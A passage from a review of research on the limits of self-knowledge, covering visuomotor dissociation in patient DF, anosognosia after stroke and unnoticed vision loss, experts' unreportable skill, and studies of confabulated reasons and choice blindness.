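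The criticism weakens the comparison with healthy people but does not explain why DF's grip still followed the width she saw. Touch also can't be the whole explanation, because when the widths come in an unpredictable order, what she felt on the last grasp can't guide how far she opens her hand for the next one. Vision must supply that information, even if touch helps her use it. Handling the objects afterwards should also have improved her estimates if a lack of touch were the only reason they were poor.

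DF's dissociation therefore still holds, but the evidence for two independent visual systems is weaker. Schenk had already reported that DF's performance depended on how a task required her to represent space. She did well when she needed to know where something was in relation to her hand, even in perceptual tasks, and badly when she needed to relate objects to each other. Schenk and Hesse also cite brain scans showing that a shape area in the ventral stream takes part in ordinary grasping. Milner and Goodale's explanation of the mirror experiment implies a further condition on their theory, that the dorsal stream stays fully engaged only if a movement ends in contact with something solid.

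### Steering a movement and making a plan

In a 1994 experiment, researchers showed DF an object, took it away and asked her two seconds later to show how she would have picked it up. Her grip no longer reflected the object's size, whereas healthy people's grips still do after 30 seconds. She could mime picking up an orange and a strawberry from memory, opening her hand wider for the orange, so she had not forgotten how to grasp things. Whitwell and colleagues conclude that she had no perception of the object to remember.

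The experiment removed the object as well as adding a delay, so DF had nothing to touch, and the result doesn't clearly show that the information lasts only as long as the movement it guides. When Hesse and Schenk had her post a card into a slot after a delay, she made no errors, so at least some of the information that guides her hand can evidently outlast the sight of the target. Healthy people did better than she did on delayed tasks when they could use surrounding landmarks.

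Even if DF remembers an angle long enough to post a card, she cannot tell anyone what the angle is or turn a card to match it. *Perceiving affordances and the problem of visually indiscernible kinds* reports that she also fails to pick the best part of an object to hold when using it. To hold a hammer properly, she would have to combine its shape with knowledge of what hammers are for.

People can therefore use visual information they cannot report to adjust a reach, a grasp or a step as they make it, without anyone telling them to. The goal of the movement usually comes from elsewhere, such as a researcher's request or something the person already knows about. Using the information more freely would mean remembering a fact, combining it with others and applying it to a new purpose, such as choosing a box that a block will fit into or warning someone about a chair in the corridor. None of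 these patients clearly does this with information they cannot report. TN's remarks about colour come closest, but he may be aware of the colours.

Researchers have looked much harder for correct guesses and accurate grasps than for plans, so the lack of examples is only moderate evidence that such use is impossible. People can also plan around an ability without access to the information it relies on. DF can decide to pick up a block without knowing its width, because experience can teach her that her hand will open far enough. DB may have learned to trust his guesses in the same way. TN could leave his cane at home on a familiar route if enough successful walks convinced him that he would avoid the furniture, even if he never learned where it was.

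## False beliefs about one's own abilities in anosognosia

In 1914 the French neurologist Joseph Babinski described two patients who overestimated their abilities, unlike people with blindsight, who underestimate theirs. A stroke in the right half of the brain had paralysed each patient's left side (hemiplegia), but neither seemed to know it. One told him it was not as if she were paralysed. Babinski coined the word anosognosia for this unawareness. According to Langer and Bogousslavsky (2025), in *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes*, he concluded that such patients were not pretending, and he excluded anyone with dementia so that general mental decline could not explain their unawareness.

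Doctors often grade the condition on a four-point scale devised by Edoardo Bisiach. Patients score 0 if they mention the paralysis when asked about their health in general, 1 if they mention it when asked about the limb, 2 if they admit it only after a demonstration, and 3 if they never admit it. Researchers usually count only scores of 2 and 3 as anosognosia. By that standard, *Anosognosia for hemiplegia* (Vocat, Staub and colleagues, 2010) found it in 32% of patients examined three days after a right-hemisphere stroke, 18% after a week, and one of the 19 who could still be examined after six months. The researchers also asked patients what the onset of their stroke had been like. Only 35% could describe their symptoms properly, and many had not thought of calling for help. Memories of the first hours of a stroke are unreliable, but these suggest that unawareness is most common at the start.

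Babinski wondered whether only damage to the right hemisphere caused anosognosia. Damage to the left hemisphere can also cause it, although it seems to be more common after damage to the right. Simioni, Basilico and Gandola (2025), in *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions*, point out that interviews require speech, which left-hemisphere damage often impairs. In one study they review, an interview identified anosognosia in 10% of patients with left-hemisphere damage, while a test using drawings and a rating scale identified it in 40%. The interview had excluded about half of the patients.

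### How much reasoning survives

People can be wrong about a paralysed arm while judging their other abilities reasonably well. Marcel, Tegner and Nimmo-Smith (2004), in *Anosognosia for plegia*, tested 64 stroke patients and found that they did not generally overestimate what they could do. No single deficit or combination of deficits accounted for every case of anosognosia. In Vocat and colleagues' study, the severity of anosognosia was unrelated to how many words patients could list in a minute, how many digits they could repeat or how flexibly they could sort shapes. Patients overestimated the number of words they could list by about four before the test and about two just after it, and those who were unaware of their paralysis were no less accurate than the others. Nobody overrated their healthy right hand.

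A person can be aware of one deficit but not another. *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect* describes a study of 57 patients in which ten knew about their weakness but not their neglect (a failure to attend to one side of space), and two knew about their neglect but not their weakness.

The evidence shows that anosognosia does not require a general collapse of reasoning, but some reasoning may still be impaired. Vocat and colleagues excluded patients with major confusion, but among the rest, those with worse anosognosia were more confused about time and place. A week after the stroke, they also did worse on a short test of general mental function (r = 0.48). In other experiments, patients with anosognosia were overconfident and inflexible when gathering information to answer a verbal problem.

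Most patients also have other deficits that could keep them from noticing the paralysis. Three days after the stroke, anosognosia correlated most strongly with loss of proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are and how they are moving (r = 0.62), and also strongly with neglect (r = 0.55). Neither deficit is necessary for anosognosia. One of Vocat and colleagues' patients had anosognosia but could feel the position of his arm, and another showed no neglect on four tests yet said he could move his paralysed arm normally. Loss of proprioception is not sufficient either, since eight patients had the worst possible score for proprioception but mentioned their paralysis without prompting.

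### How the mismatch disappears

When a healthy person decides to raise an arm, the brain sends a command to the muscles and predicts how the movement will feel and look. A part of the motor system called the comparator then compares this prediction with feedback from the senses. If the arm has stayed down, the two don't match, and the person notices that something is wrong.

In *Assessment of anosognosia for motor impairments*, Aimola Davies, White and Davies describe an imaginary stroke patient who can still detect failed movements. When he tries to lift his paralysed arm, the comparator detects the mismatch between the expected and actual movement, and a glance confirms that the arm has not moved. This may be enough to make him give up his lifelong belief that he can move it. In a real patient, this process could fail at any of the three stages.

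The neurologist Kenneth Heilman proposed that some patients with anosognosia no longer form an intention to move the paralysed limb. Their brains therefore predict no movement, and they have no mismatch to notice when the limb stays still. Recordings from one patient's chest muscles support this theory. These muscles normally tighten on both sides when someone tries to move either arm, even a paralysed one, but this patient's did not tighten during attempts to move the left arm. In another patient, however, the muscles became active when the patient imagined two-handed actions, so the theory may be true of only some patients.

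Patients may instead lack sensory information about the paralysis because they cannot feel the arm or do not attend to that side, as Babinski suggested. This explanation fits the correlations with proprioception and neglect. But the eight patients with no proprioception who knew about their paralysis show that people can find out in other ways, such as by looking.

Finally, the comparison may fail, so that the prediction replaces the report and the patient feels a movement that never happened. In *Updating beliefs beyond the here-and-now*, Kirsch, Mathys and colleagues (2021) mention their earlier experiment, in which patients with anosognosia had the illusion of moving a paralysed arm when they planned the movement themselves, but not when they expected someone else to move it. This suggests that the illusion comes from the prediction that accompanies one's own commands. But only 26% of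 Vocat and colleagues' patients reported illusions of movement in the first days, and the illusions were only weakly related to anosognosia at that stage, so they cannot explain most cases.

### Why the belief survives the evidence

A lost mismatch explains why someone fails to notice that their arm did not move on a particular occasion, but not why they still believe they can move it after nurses have washed and dressed them for a week. Aimola Davies and colleagues describe a 1981 study of 55 patients with right-hemisphere strokes, of whom 25 did not report their paralysis even when asked whether they could move the limb. When examiners asked these 25 to try, 11 admitted that they could not move it or could do so only with difficulty, but the admission usually did not last. The other 14 still denied their paralysis after at least three demonstrations.

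Davies, Aimola Davies and Coltheart (2005), in *Anosognosia and the two-factor theory of delusions*, explain anosognosia with a theory of single-subject delusions that follow brain damage. In this theory, one factor explains where the false belief comes from, and a second explains why the person does not reject it. In anosognosia, the first factor is poor feedback from the paralysed side, which leaves the old belief "I can move my arm" unchallenged. The second is a cognitive impairment that keeps the person from giving proper weight to other evidence. Someone with only the first factor could still learn of the paralysis from a doctor.

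The delusion that an impostor has replaced one's wife is a new and strange belief, so something has to explain why it occurred to the person. In anosognosia, the belief that one can move one's arm was true until the stroke and will persist if nothing corrects it, so the second factor alone might be enough to explain it. Marcel and colleagues found patients who noticed that a movement had failed but quickly forgot the failure, and who seemed unable to update their long-term knowledge of their bodies. In these patients the comparison apparently worked, but the belief stayed false.

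In Vocat and colleagues' study, severe neglect and severe proprioceptive loss together made unawareness more likely than either did alone. Three days after the stroke, 14 of the 18 patients with both deficits showed some unawareness, compared with 8 of the 16 with only one and 2 of the 14 with neither. Some of the eight unaware patients with only one severe deficit may also have had a milder form of the other, because "severe" meant only worse than the group's median.

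The same patients rated how well they could do four everyday tasks, such as opening a bottle, then tried them and rated themselves again. The table gives the percentage who overrated what they could do with the paralysed or weakened arm.

| Time since stroke | Before trying | Just after trying | 15 minutes later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three days | 69% | 54% | 47% |
| One week | 52% | 53% | 55% |

Three days after the stroke, trying the tasks corrected some patients' beliefs about their abilities. After a week, it made no difference, perhaps because the patients who could learn from failure had already done so.

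Kirsch and colleagues looked more closely at this learning in 26 patients with paralysed left sides, 11 of whom had anosognosia. Patients estimated how well they could do a two-handed action, attempted it, judged the attempt, and estimated their ability again. They did this once with the objects on their left and once on their right. In the patients with anosognosia, neglect seemed to affect how much a failure they had observed changed their expectations for next time, but not how they judged the attempt they had just made.

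The researchers suggest that patients give too little weight to evidence from the neglected side. Suppose a patient first rates her ability at 8 out of 10 and then rates her attempt at 2. If she gives the two ratings equal weight, her new estimate is 5. If she gives the attempt a weight of only a quarter, her new estimate is 6.5, and she will still expect to do fairly well at something she cannot do. The experiment was small, and each patient did the task only once on each side, so the researchers could not observe gradual learning. If they are right, neglect can act as both factors, by hiding the arm from the patient and by weakening the effect of the failures she does notice.

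A different explanation is that patients cannot bear the truth. In the 1950s, the physician Edwin Weinstein and the psychologist Robert Kahn argued that denial comes from traits the patient already had, such as an intolerance of weakness. Vocat and colleagues found no link between anosognosia and optimism or the patients' own ratings of their mood. Simioni and colleagues describe a man who completely denied his paralysis. After doctors stimulated the balance organs of his inner ear, his anosognosia score fell from 3 to 0 and stayed at 0 for two days. That treatment would be unlikely to remove a wish to avoid bad news. Motives may still influence what some patients say.

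### Losing sight without noticing

People also fail to notice losses of vision surprisingly often. Michel, Gao and colleagues (2024) propose in *When visual metacognition fails* that noticing a loss takes three steps. The brain has to form an expectation of what normal vision would deliver, compare it with the signal from the eyes, and interpret any mismatch as a problem with one's sight. On their account, if there is no mismatch, people go on believing that they see normally.

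The brain sometimes fills in missing visual information, and the person mistakes the result for sight. This may happen in Anton syndrome, a rare condition in which people become completely blind, usually after damage to both sides of the visual cortex, and do not know it. One patient said a comb in front of him was a small exercise book. When asked whether the image might come from his memory, he insisted that he saw it. Other patients deny their blindness without describing anything, so filling in cannot explain every case.

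The injury may also destroy a person's expectation of what they should see, along with the sight itself. The brain's colour areas may be needed both to see colours and to imagine them, so a person who loses these areas may have nothing to compare a grey world with. One man described coloured objects as greyish and, when doctors told him of his deficit, was astonished and blamed the lighting. He said he had not minded colourless food, because one simply knows that spinach is green. When an eye disease progresses slowly, the expectation may instead change with the sight until the damaged view seems normal.

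The first row of this table covers hemianopia, the loss of half the visual field after brain damage, and the second covers age-related macular degeneration, which destroys the centre of the retina.

| Condition | Unaware of the loss |
|---|---|
| Hemianopia | 19% to 88%, depending on the study |
| Macular degeneration | 56% of 153 people; 84% to 98% in other studies |

Some of the 153 people had blind areas 30 degrees across, about the size of a hand at arm's length. The estimates for hemianopia probably vary so widely partly because researchers tested people at different times after the stroke. The study that found 19% tested people within a week, and one that found 62% tested them within a day. Michel and colleagues also cite an official estimate that only half of people with open-angle glaucoma, in which pressure damages the optic nerve, know that they have it. This figure is weaker evidence,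 because people in the early stages may have little loss of sight to notice.

The framework implies that people should notice a partial loss more easily than a complete one, because forming expectations requires some working visual cortex. Several patients did become aware of their blindness or colour loss only as their sight began to return. But by then they had also had more time to bump into things and hear about their loss from doctors. A better test would compare partial and complete losses at the same interval after injury. The framework is also rather flexible, because it explains unawareness of a sudden loss by a missing expectation and of a gradual loss by an adapted one.

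People with hemianopia usually accept that they have lost some of their sight once a doctor maps their visual field, though a few remain unaware for months. In terms of the two-factor theory, most of them have only the first factor, unlike the patients who denied their paralysis after three demonstrations.

The third step, judging the mismatch, may fail in dementia. About 75% of people with frontotemporal dementia, which shrinks the frontal and temporal lobes, lack awareness of their illness, and those with more frontal shrinkage are less aware. This fits the low M-ratio for visual judgements found in some surgical patients with prefrontal damage, though frontotemporal dementia also impairs many other abilities.

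Unawareness in Alzheimer's disease may have another explanation. In what Michel and colleagues call the cognitive awareness model, a comparator checks each performance against a personal database of what the person can do. A patient may fail to detect a poor performance, detect it without becoming aware of it, or become aware of it without storing it, so their picture of their own abilities remains years out of date. This last failure resembles what happened in Marcel and colleagues' patients who forgot their failed movements. However, people with Alzheimer's disease who are less aware do not always have worse memories. Their unawareness also tends to persist or worsen, whereas patients with Anton syndrome usually learn over time that they are blind.

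### Denying a deficit and adapting to it

Patients sometimes act as if they knew about a disability they deny. Some who say they can walk stay in bed without complaint. People with hemianopia who report nothing wrong may turn their heads more often to bring things into the working half of their visual field. Michel and colleagues note that turning the head makes the loss less noticeable, but that people who catch themselves doing it may begin to wonder why.

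Cocchini, Beschin and Della Sala, in *Unawareness for motor impairment and distorted perception of task difficulty*, compared two ways of testing awareness in 71 stroke patients with a weak or paralysed arm. In the first, patients rated their ability to do two-handed tasks, and the researchers compared these ratings with their carers' ratings. In the second, patients chose the easier task in each of 16 pairs of everyday tasks. One task in each pair needed one hand, such as combing one's hair, and the other needed two, such as folding a sheet. Patients who know that one arm does not work should choose the one-handed task nearly every time.

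Of the 33 patients who overrated themselves, 15 still chose tasks as aware patients do, while 18 failed both the self-rating and choice tests. Another four rated themselves accurately but chose too many two-handed tasks. Patients who failed the choice test averaged 236 points out of 405, close to the 241 of healthy people who were free to use both hands, whereas aware patients averaged 387. The unaware patients evidently judged the tasks sensibly but assumed that both their arms worked.

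The results from the 15 patients are suggestive, but some patients may have scored close to the cut-offs. The choice test also requires a conscious judgement, so it does not measure purely unspoken knowledge. In an earlier experiment by the neurologist Vilayanur Ramachandran, patients with anosognosia consistently chose two-handed tasks, and he concluded that they had no hidden knowledge of their paralysis.

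The wording of a question can also bring out knowledge that a patient otherwise denies. Marcel and colleagues asked patients how well they could do certain two-handed tasks, and then how well the examiner could do them if he were in the patient's condition. Some overestimated their own ability but not the examiner's. These patients could evidently work out what a person in their condition could do, but did not apply the answer to themselves. Beliefs about oneself may be harder to revise than beliefs about someone else, or the patients may have partly known their limits and not wanted to say so.

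The opposite pattern, in which patients accept the paralysis but not its consequences, is potentially more dangerous. Aimola Davies and colleagues describe an 89-year-old woman who, six months after a stroke, rated the strength of her paralysed left hand at zero out of ten. She used a wheelchair, but still insisted that she could walk upstairs by herself if people would let her. Marcel and colleagues found that unawareness of the consequences was more common and lasted longer than unawareness of the paralysis.

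### The costs of a false belief

In the largest study of the consequences, *Frequency, Determinants, and Consequences of Anosognosia in Acute Stroke* (1996), Pedersen, Jørgensen and colleagues assessed 566 patients on admission to hospital in Copenhagen and found anosognosia in 21%. They then used regression to separate its effect on recovery from the effects of other factors. Anosognosia predicted a score 11.5 points lower at discharge on the Barthel Index, a 100-point scale of independence in activities such as eating, washing and walking. It also predicted a 4.4 times higher likelihood of dying in hospital and, for survivors, roughly half the chance of going on to live independently.

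The figure of 4.4 is probably an odds ratio, because it comes from a logistic regression. If 10% of comparable patients without anosognosia died, an odds ratio of 4.4 would mean that about 33% of those with it died. That is 3.3 times the rate, which would still be a very large difference.

The false belief may not have caused the higher death rate among patients with anosognosia. Larger strokes cause more deaths, and Vocat and colleagues found that a week after the stroke, patients with larger lesions had worse anosognosia (r = 0.57). The Copenhagen team measured the severity of each stroke from its symptoms, which only partly reflect the size of the lesion. Unawareness could therefore partly be a sign of extensive damage that the severity score missed. Nurses in Vocat and colleagues' study also rated patients with anosognosia as more passive and less interested in their care, which could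 result from the belief that nothing is wrong or directly from the brain damage.

Neglect is a less likely explanation for the Copenhagen results. Pedersen, Jørgensen and colleagues (1997) studied 602 patients in a companion paper, *Hemineglect in acute stroke-incidence and prognostic implications*. They found that neglect had no independent effect on death, discharge scores or independent living after they adjusted for anosognosia and other factors. But the two conditions often occur together, so it is hard to separate their effects with regression. In *Neglect and Anosognosia After First-Ever Stroke*, Appelros, Karlsson and colleagues (2002) studied patients from a whole community, including those treated outside hospital, and found that both conditions influenced disability.

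*Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke Rehabilitation* (2001) reports on 46 patients assessed about a month after their strokes with an interview and a choice between one-handed and two-handed tasks. Anosognosia appeared in 28% of those with right-hemisphere damage, most of whom had large lesions and neglect. It also appeared in 24% of those with left-hemisphere damage, who mostly had small lesions, normal sensation and no attention problems. Lesion size and neglect therefore can't easily explain anosognosia in the left-hemisphere group. In both groups, patients with anosognosia failed to keep to safety measures when they left rehabilitation and later needed help with daily activities.

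But that group contained only four people with anosognosia, and Simioni and colleagues note that the interview had identified none of them. They admitted their paralysis but still chose two-handed tasks, so their unsafe behaviour is evidence about the beliefs that guide action, not about what patients say. The choice test and the measure of safety also overlap, since someone who picks tasks that need two working hands is already behaving somewhat unsafely.

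Evidence that patients with anosognosia fall more often than other stroke patients is mixed. Kirsch and colleagues mention that they do, but *Anosognosia for Hemiplegia and Falls After Stroke* (Byrd, Strang and colleagues, 2023) found no statistically significant relationship, which does not rule out a modest effect. Some patients who deny their paralysis may rarely try to get up, either because they are passive or because they take the disability into account without acknowledging it. The study also found by chance that clinicians had recorded every patient as aware of their physical limitations, although some were not. Staff who rely on such records will not know which patients need closer supervision.

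People who do not believe they are ill also have little reason to accept treatment. Azouvi and Peskine (2012), in *Anosognosia and denial after right hemisphere stroke*, warn that anosognosia can reduce patients' motivation for rehabilitation. Unawareness may also be one reason some people with glaucoma do not seek care or use their treatment. One patient said he might be worried if he had symptoms. Glaucoma damages the optic nerve permanently, so once such patients notice a loss, treatment can only protect their remaining sight.

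The belief may also bring some comfort. The families of Babinski's patients saw it as a mercy and asked him not to correct it. Langer and Bogousslavsky cite evidence that stroke patients who overestimate their abilities report better mood and quality of life, but they also cite studies in which unaware patients were depressed as often as others. They suggest that denial may protect patients in the first days but hinder them later, when recovery depends on practising movements they believe they can already make.

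## What experts can and cannot report about their own skill

Unlike patients with anosognosia, who are wrong about what they can do, experts usually know what they can do but often cannot say how they do it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in the 1960s that "we can know more than we can tell", and gave the example of a familiar face, which people recognise in a crowd without being able to say how. Such knowledge, called tacit knowledge, guides skilled action, but people cannot fully put it into words.

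Some tacit knowledge began as instructions the learner could once recite, but some, like the ball-catchers' use of their angle of gaze, was never in words.

### From stated rules to fast procedures

A learner driver changes gear by recalling her instructor's instructions to press the clutch, move the lever and release the clutch. She holds each instruction in mind as she carries it out, so she could repeat it to a passenger. Psychologists call knowledge that a person can state "declarative" and knowledge of how to perform a task "procedural".

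In *Acquisition of cognitive skill* (1982), the psychologist John Anderson explained how practice turns instructions that people can state into skills they perform automatically. For example, a learner driver comes to change gear when the engine strains without recalling any rule. She also merges steps that always follow each other into one. After some months, she decides to change gear and finds that she has done it. The steps in between no longer pass through working memory, the small amount of information that people can hold in mind and talk about. She can report the decision and the result but little else, which may be why experts often remember their own movements poorly.

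In *Toward an instance theory of automatization* (1988), Gordon Logan proposed instead that practice replaces working out an answer with remembering it. A child who adds 4 and 3 by counting on her fingers eventually just remembers that the answer is 7, so on this account she has no hidden counting to report as an adult. Under either theory, experts who explain a task have to reconstruct the steps, perhaps from their training or from watching their own hands, and they may miss some.

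### What surgeons leave out

A cricothyrotomy is an emergency operation to open the airway through the front of the neck. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) compared a list of 46 steps, drawn from interviews with three surgeons, with what three other experts said while teaching the operation.

| Kind of step | Number on the list | Average number left out |
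|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 (71%) |
| Actions | 27 | 14 (51%) |
| Decisions | 5 | 3.6 (73%) |

The experts mentioned only about 40% of the steps. They explained how to perform an action, as well as what to do, for just 13% of the actions. In later interviews they described 44% of the steps from memory, and an interviewer's questions raised this to 66%.

Experts may leave out steps that they consider unnecessary, and teachers also simplify on purpose. Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008) tried to rule this out in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, a study of colonoscopy, the examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. They asked three surgeons, all known as outstanding teachers, to think aloud and be as thorough as possible while trainees watched. In this very small sample, the surgeons mentioned 46% to 61% of the essential steps and explained how to do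 26% to 50% of them. They mentioned 25% to 43% of the decisions on the researchers' list, which included judging how hard one can push without harming the patient. When the researchers asked afterwards for a full description, including anything they had left out, the surgeons still did not cover everything.

### Cognitive task analysis

Cognitive task analysis is a way of interviewing experts to recover the steps they leave out. In the colonoscopy study, the interviewer watched each surgeon's video and asked about the decisions behind the movements. She then broke the procedure into steps and decision points, listed the options at each decision, and combined the three surgeons' answers into one document that trainees could read before an operation. The work took about 30 hours. Other fields typically use two to five experts, because one expert may supply a step that another forgets.

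Much expert knowledge seems to be hard to recall without prompting rather than lost. Sullivan and colleagues say that experts have "literally lost access" to the steps of an automatic skill, but their own results suggest that this is too strong, since the surgeons they studied supplied many of the missing steps when asked the right questions.

However, a surgeon who answers such questions may be watching himself on film and working out a sensible reason for his decision, as a colleague could, rather than remembering how he made it. This makes little difference to a trainee. Sullivan and colleagues cite two randomised studies in surgery in which teaching based on these interviews improved learning. Those results show that the interviews produce good instructions, but the instructions may not describe how the expert makes decisions.

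### Learning without stated rules

Psychologists have tried to produce tacit knowledge in the laboratory by giving people tasks whose rules nobody tells them. In *On the relationship between task performance and associated verbalizable knowledge* (1984), Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent asked people to manage a simulated sugar factory. On each turn they set the size of the workforce and saw the resulting output, which followed a hidden rule:

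output = 2 × workforce − previous output,

with the workforce in hundreds, output in thousands of tons, and a random change of up to 1 added. The target was 9. If output is 6 and the manager hires 9 hundred workers, output jumps to 12 and then falls back to 6, leaving the random changes aside. The manager does better by choosing a number halfway between the last output and the target, in this case 7 or 8.

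When people managed a simulated factory, practice improved their control of it but not their answers to written questions about how it behaved. Instruction improved their answers, but improved their control only if they also had to talk through their choices while making them. These results are weaker evidence of skill without reportable knowledge than they appear. Buchner, Funke and Berry pointed out in 1995 that people who control the factory well keep it near its target, and so see few of the situations the questions ask about. They may still be able to report what they know about the situations they have met.

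Arthur Reber's *Implicit learning of artificial grammars* (1967) introduced the letter-string task later used to study blind insight. Volunteers memorised letter strings without knowing that the strings followed rules. They could then classify new strings well above chance, though they could not state the rules. Reber concluded that they had absorbed the rules unconsciously. In 1990, Pierre Perruchet and Chantal Pacteau found that people who had studied only pairs of letters did about as well as those who had studied whole strings. Knowing which letters tend to go together is therefore enough for much of this performance, and people can often report this knowledge.

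Philosophers often cite chick sexing as an example of tacit knowledge. Hatchery workers quickly and very accurately sort day-old chicks by tiny differences in the genital area, supposedly without being able to say how. In *Sexing day-old chicks* (1987), Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar tested how much of this skill can be taught in words. They gave beginners brief instructions to look at a particular structure and judge whether it was convex rather than flat or concave. The beginners' accuracy on photographs of difficult cases rose from slightly above chance to about the level of a group of experts. Sorting live chicks at speed still takes practice, and experts may not use the feature described in the instructions. But a skill that seems impossible to explain can depend on a feature that a teacher could describe in a sentence or two.

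All three cases support a weaker claim than the one they are known for. People often learn more than they report unprompted, but the part they cannot state tends to look smaller when researchers ask better questions or examine the task more closely.

### Typists and the screen

In *Cognitive illusions of authorship reveal hierarchical error detection in skilled typists* (2010), Logan and Matthew Crump report a clearer dissociation. Their computer secretly corrected some of the typists' errors and inserted errors into some correctly typed words. When asked, typists tended to take credit for the corrected words and blame for the inserted errors. However, people usually slow down just after a mistake, and the typists slowed after their own errors even when the screen showed the right word. They did not slow after errors the computer had inserted.

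Logan and Crump conclude that typists detect errors in two ways, by looking at the screen and by monitoring their keystrokes. The typists monitored their keystrokes accurately enough to adjust their speed, but their reports mostly followed the screen. The patient with prefrontal damage showed a similar split, adjusting to difficult Stroop trials without noticing the difficulty. The typists, however, had healthy brains, and the screen was showing them false evidence. Trusting it was reasonable, because outside an experiment the screen almost always shows what a typist typed.

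Typists also know little about the layout they use. In *What skilled typists don't know about the QWERTY keyboard* (2014), Snyder, Logan and colleagues found that people who typed 72 words a minute on average could place only about 15 letters correctly on a blank keyboard.

### Inferring the causes of a choice

Drivers and typists may be unable to describe how they move, but people nearly always have an answer when asked why they chose something. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people are aware of their choices but infer the causes from general beliefs about why people do things, rather than by observing their own thinking. Their answers will be right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong otherwise.

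In one study, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. People preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

Nisbett and Wilson also drew on a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, who asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach both at once. One solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third said that this hint had helped, even after persistent questioning. Some people had first seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found did not help. All of them said that the twirled weight had helped them and the swinging cord had not.

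Nisbett and Nancy Bellows had women read a job application and varied five details in it, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each detail had influenced each rating. Observers who had not read the application guessed what effect such details would have. The table gives the correlations.

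| Rating | Readers' reports and actual effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers were accurate only about intelligence, where everyone knows what ought to count, and the observers were just as accurate (0.98). Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter test, in which a correct report is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who knows the general situation.

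This is a good test, but the experiment used it weakly. Each correlation seems to compare only five pairs of averages, one for each detail. With so few, chance alone would often produce correlations as far from zero as −0.31 or 0.14, so the low figures are very imprecise. Observers' guesses about intelligence were also so good that readers could hardly have done better. Critics who reanalysed the data concluded that the readers did have some access to the causes of their judgements.

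### Choice blindness

The stocking study shows that position influenced the group, but it cannot show that any one person's explanation was false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) devised a way to show this in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision*. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

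People noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Even with unlimited time to choose and faces that looked less alike, they noticed no more than 27%. Their explanations after a swap were as detailed, emotional and confident as their explanations of real choices. Some people cited features that only the face they had been handed had. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had chosen, such as a smile, while holding a photograph of a solemn woman. Hall (2010) found the same effect for taste and smell, with people noticing no more than half of the swaps between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

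Choice blindness supports Nisbett and Wilson's claim that people can invent reasons and sincerely believe them. It is weaker evidence about ordinary explanations, because someone holding a photograph they believe they chose can reasonably assume they liked it, and so looks for what they might have liked. If the photographs had not been switched, the same person might have remembered the real reason. Johansson and colleagues mention the possibility that invention is the norm but draw no conclusions about the mechanism.

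### Criticisms of Nisbett and Wilson

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argue that position may not have directly caused the choices in the stocking study, as the study assumes. Shoppers might have examined the stockings from left to right and switched to the next pair whenever it was as good as the last. Because the four pairs were identical, this rule would lead them to the far right. They would then be correct to deny that they had chosen a pair for its position, though they would still have failed to mention the rule they followed.

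A commentary published with Newell and Shanks's article attributes this failure to the experiment's design. The stockings were identical, so people had no good reason to prefer one, and any reason they gave would be wrong. Drawing conclusions about self-knowledge from such a case is like testing colour vision in dim light. The comparison is fair for the stocking experiment, but Maier's volunteers had a real cause to report, and most missed it.

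*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a more basic objection, that researchers have confused a mental process with its causes. A person may be aware of comparing two pairs of stockings without knowing what led them to favour one. On this view, the stocking study shows that people didn't know what caused their choices, and leaves open how well they can observe themselves deciding. This narrows Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion, though people who ask "Why did you choose that?" usually want to know the causes.

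Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, that people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that none of the studies alerted people beforehand to watch their own thinking. Sher and Winkielman (2014) defend the general idea of unconscious influence against Newell and Shanks. They argue that it amounts to a dissociation between cognition and metacognition, and that the structure of the mind makes such dissociations likely.

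### Comparing reports with a person's own choices

To test whether people accurately report how they make choices, an experiment has to establish how each person actually chose. Earlier studies of choices between options with several features usually assumed that everyone weighed all the features in the same ideal way. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) instead inferred each person's method from their choices.

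In three of the five studies, people made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, each described by nine features in a table. The researchers told them to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it. Afterwards they rated how much each feature had mattered and said whether they had used each of three shortcuts. The shortcuts were to choose by a single feature, to treat all the features they cared about as equally important, and to consider only which option was better on each feature, not by how much. The third shortcut can be used alone or with either of the others, so there are six possible methods, including the full calculation without shortcuts.

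Different methods can lead to different choices. Suppose a renter gives size a weight of 0.6, the kitchen 0.4 and quiet 0.3. Home A scores 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 on these features, and home B scores 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5.

| Method | Home A | Home B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply every score by its weight and add | 0.75 | 0.69 | A |
| Size only | 0.9 | 0.5 | A |
| Equal weights | 1.5 | 1.6 | B |
| Add the weights of the features on which a home is better | 0.6 | 0.7 | B |

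A computer program can use such differences over 100 choices to estimate which method and weights fit a person best. Morris and colleagues checked the program on simulated people whose methods they knew. Only 40% of the real participants used the full calculation, so the older studies had compared most people's reports with a method those people did not use.

In the other two studies, new volunteers acted as observers. Each saw all the choices of one earlier participant and tried to report that person's weights and method, with a bonus for accuracy. The original participants had received no such bonus.

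| | Homes, same pairs for all | Homes, new pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| People choosing | 237 | 251 | 235 |
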